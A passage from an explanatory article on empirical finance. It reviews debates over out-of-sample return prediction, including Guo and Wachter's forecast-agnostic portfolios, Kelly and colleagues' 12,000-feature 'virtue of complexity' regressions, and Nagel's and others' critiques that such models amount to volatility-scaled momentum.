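Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) studied similar portfolios and reached the opposite conclusion, because they asked whether the portfolios earned more than stocks. Guo and Wachter consider that test too strict. A portfolio whose average stock holding is close to zero can earn less than the market and still improve the returns of someone who already owns stocks. Guo and Wachter calculated that, for an investor with γ = 3, adding a combination of the portfolios raised the monthly return, after the penalty for risk, from 0.25% to 0.37%.

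The simulations in which R²_OOS could hardly distinguish genuine predictors from useless ones give a clearer result for alpha. The table shows percentiles of the average monthly alpha across the 46 predictors.

| Simulated predictors | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | −0.073% | −0.004% | 0.056% |
| Genuine | 0.026% | 0.112% | 0.207% |

The corresponding average in the real data is 0.097%, which useless predictors would rarely reach. It is lower than 0.161% because it weights each predictor equally, regardless of record length. Guo and Wachter estimate the test's power at close to 95%. That fits their more elaborate simulations, but the percentiles in the table imply roughly 85%. The average in-sample t-statistic is also higher in both sets of simulations (1.34 and 1.67) than in the real data (1.07), so the true power may be lower still.

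Portfolios that sized positions with the estimated slopes did less well, because they took their largest risks early, when the slopes were least reliable. In the simulations, adding them to the forecast-agnostic portfolios began to help only with about 20 times as much data.

None of this helps someone who starts using the published predictors today, since these trading rules stopped working after the original studies' samples ended. Guo and Wachter advise against trading on published predictors, but suggest that an investor who privately finds an equally well-supported one might still profit from it. That advice depends on their view that other investors' trading caused the decline.

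### Twelve thousand features and twelve months of data

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) took nearly the opposite approach in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more coefficients than observations can do better. They turned 15 predictors of the American stock market into as many as 12,000 features, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the predictors, and fitted regressions on rolling windows, some only 12 months long.

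A regression with 12,000 coefficients can fit 12 returns exactly in infinitely many ways. The model uses the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, or a ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients further. According to Guo and Wachter, the forecasts had a negative R²_OOS, but with suitable shrinkage, portfolios based on them had positive information ratios. An information ratio is a portfolio's alpha divided by the volatility of the part of its return that the market does not explain. An earlier discussion paper with the same title as theirs credits much of the gain to a "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

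Forecasts can have a negative R²_OOS and a positive information ratio because they can get the direction right but be too large. The dispute is about whether the model learned the direction from the data. Brown (2025) reports in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* that at least six papers had challenged the findings by August 2025.

### Did the model learn anything?

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that with 12 months of data it could not have. When a regression has more features than observations, each forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window. Returns from months whose predictor values resemble today's get more weight. With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months depends almost entirely on the distance between their 15 original predictor values:

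similarity ≈ exp(−2 × squared distance)

Predictors such as the dividend-price ratio change slowly, so the month most similar to today is usually the most recent one. The model therefore gives recent returns the most weight, which makes it a momentum strategy that buys after prices have risen. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months look different from today, so all the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions. The model would behave this way even if momentum had never been profitable.

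Nagel built a simple rule that does the same thing. It averages the last 12 returns with steadily declining weights and divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. When he included this rule as a factor alongside the market, the large model's alpha fell by about two thirds and its t-statistic was 0.95.

He also ran two tests on altered data. In one, he added an artificial series to the returns to make them tend to reverse instead of continue. In the other, he randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to each predictor, which removes much of its information about returns but keeps its persistence and volatility. The table gives annual information ratios.

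| Data | Model with 12,000 features | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Predictor shocks randomly flipped | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The model kept buying after rises even when that had become a losing strategy, and it did nearly as well with scrambled predictors as with real ones. Nagel acknowledges that the flipped shocks still carry information about volatility, so the test doesn't rule out every relation between predictors and returns. But together the two results are strong evidence that the model did not learn its strategy from the 12 returns in each window. Almost all the gains came before the 1970s.

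Nagel expects large models to beat artificially small ones if the sample is long enough and the shrinkage is appropriate. He doubts only that financial samples are long enough for the gain to be large.

Daniel Buncic, also in 2025, objected to how Kelly and colleagues scored their models with random features. They drew the features many times, measured performance for each draw and averaged the results. Nagel reports that when Buncic averaged the forecasts before measuring performance, the advantage of larger models disappeared. Averaging forecasts removes some of their noise, and it helps small models most because their forecasts vary more from draw to draw, whereas forecasts from models with 12,000 features hardly vary.

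Errors in the predictors are a different problem. According to Nagel, a 2025 paper by Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi shows that these errors can limit the benefit of complexity. Twelve thousand features computed from the same 15 mismeasured series all inherit their errors, so adding more features cannot average them out.

Kelly and Malamud (*Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, 2025) reply that complex models can learn in small samples, and they distinguish the number of coefficients from a model's effective complexity. Against Buncic, they argue that an average over many small models is itself a complex model. That is a fair definition, but forecasters have more reason to care whether one huge regression beats an average of small ones, and Buncic's result suggests that it does not.

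They also ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones, and the strategy no longer worked. Nagel objects that these predictors had constant volatility, so the test removed the volatility timing along with any real information. The strategy still works with his flipped shocks, which keep the changes in volatility. His answer to the placebo test seems convincing, but Kelly and Malamud maintain in the November 2025 version of their reply that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings.

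*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticises Kelly and colleagues for leaving out the intercept and not centring their features on zero. (Hui Guo, the lead author, is not the Guo who wrote with Wachter.) Features with a nonzero mean can act as an intercept, so the forecasts partly track the average return in the training window. When Guo and colleagues centred the features, the timing ability vanished. This fits well with Nagel's explanation, because the average return over the last 12 months is a simple momentum signal.

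They also compared squared errors, using windows of 12, 60 and 120 months and between 2 and 12,000 features. Without a penalty, the error peaked when there were as many features as months, then fell as the model grew. With a very strong ridge penalty, the error was lower at every size, and the forecasts were practically identical to the historical average. Neither version beat that average, so the fall in error need not mean that larger models find more signal.

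Guo, Huang and colleagues conclude that the standard predictors lack true forecasting power. They prove that if all the true slopes are zero, the best penalty is infinite and the model reduces to the historical average, which is what they observe. But weak predictors would produce much the same result in such short windows. By the 1/t rule, even a single predictor with a population R-squared of 0.14% should forecast worse than the average when estimated on 120 months of data. The result is good evidence against the large model as a forecasting tool, but much weaker evidence against the predictors.

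### Profits are noisy too

Judging a forecast by profit instead of squared error still requires a long sample. An annual Sharpe or information ratio has a standard error of about one divided by the square root of the number of years. The large model's ratio of 0.26 is statistically significant over about 90 years of data, with a t-statistic of 2.4, but over 35 years the same ratio would have a t-statistic of only 1.5.

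For a single weak predictor, profit is only a moderately better test than R²_OOS. With a population R-squared of 0.14%, a profit test would need about 160 years of monthly returns to have an even chance of significance at the 5% level, even if the predictor's sign were known. That is a quarter of the time R²_OOS would need, but still far too long. Guo and Wachter's test has high power mainly because it averages over 46 predictors, so it can show that the group contained real information but not which predictors contained it.

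Trading costs can also turn a correct forecast into a loss. Suppose the market moves by 0.7% on a typical day and a forecaster gets 55% of the directions right. Betting the same amount each day earns 0.07% of the position on average. If the forecasts change direction every other day, the investor must close the position and open the opposite one each time, so they trade its full value once a day on average. A cost of 0.07% per dollar traded would wipe out the profit. At 52% accuracy, a cost of 0.028% would be enough. Slow-moving predictors are much cheaper to follow, but they give fewer independent chances to be right.

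A researcher whose R²_OOS is disappointing can turn to accuracy, the Sharpe ratio or alpha, each of which can be computed with different benchmarks and periods. Suppose the forecasts are useless and the researcher reports either the share of correct signs or the average profit, whichever looks better. With a κ of 0.55, the two test statistics have a correlation of about 0.74, so the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 8%, and each additional measure raises that chance.

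Even with one measure, which portfolio ranks higher can depend on how many features the researcher tests. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares portfolios that use all of a large set of features with portfolios that select a few of them. The selective portfolios have the higher Sharpe ratio once the feature set is large enough, but at smaller sizes the portfolios that use every feature do better.

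Guo and Wachter designed their portfolios after the poor R²_OOS of these predictors was well known. In their defence, they publish both measures for all 46 predictors, simulate how often useless ones would succeed, and find similar results with other volatility targets. Researchers testing a new predictor can go further by choosing a measure that suits the decision the forecasts will inform, before they score any forecasts. For example, a fund that will only bet on direction could commit to judging forecasts by alpha after trading costs, and still publish R²_OOS next to it.
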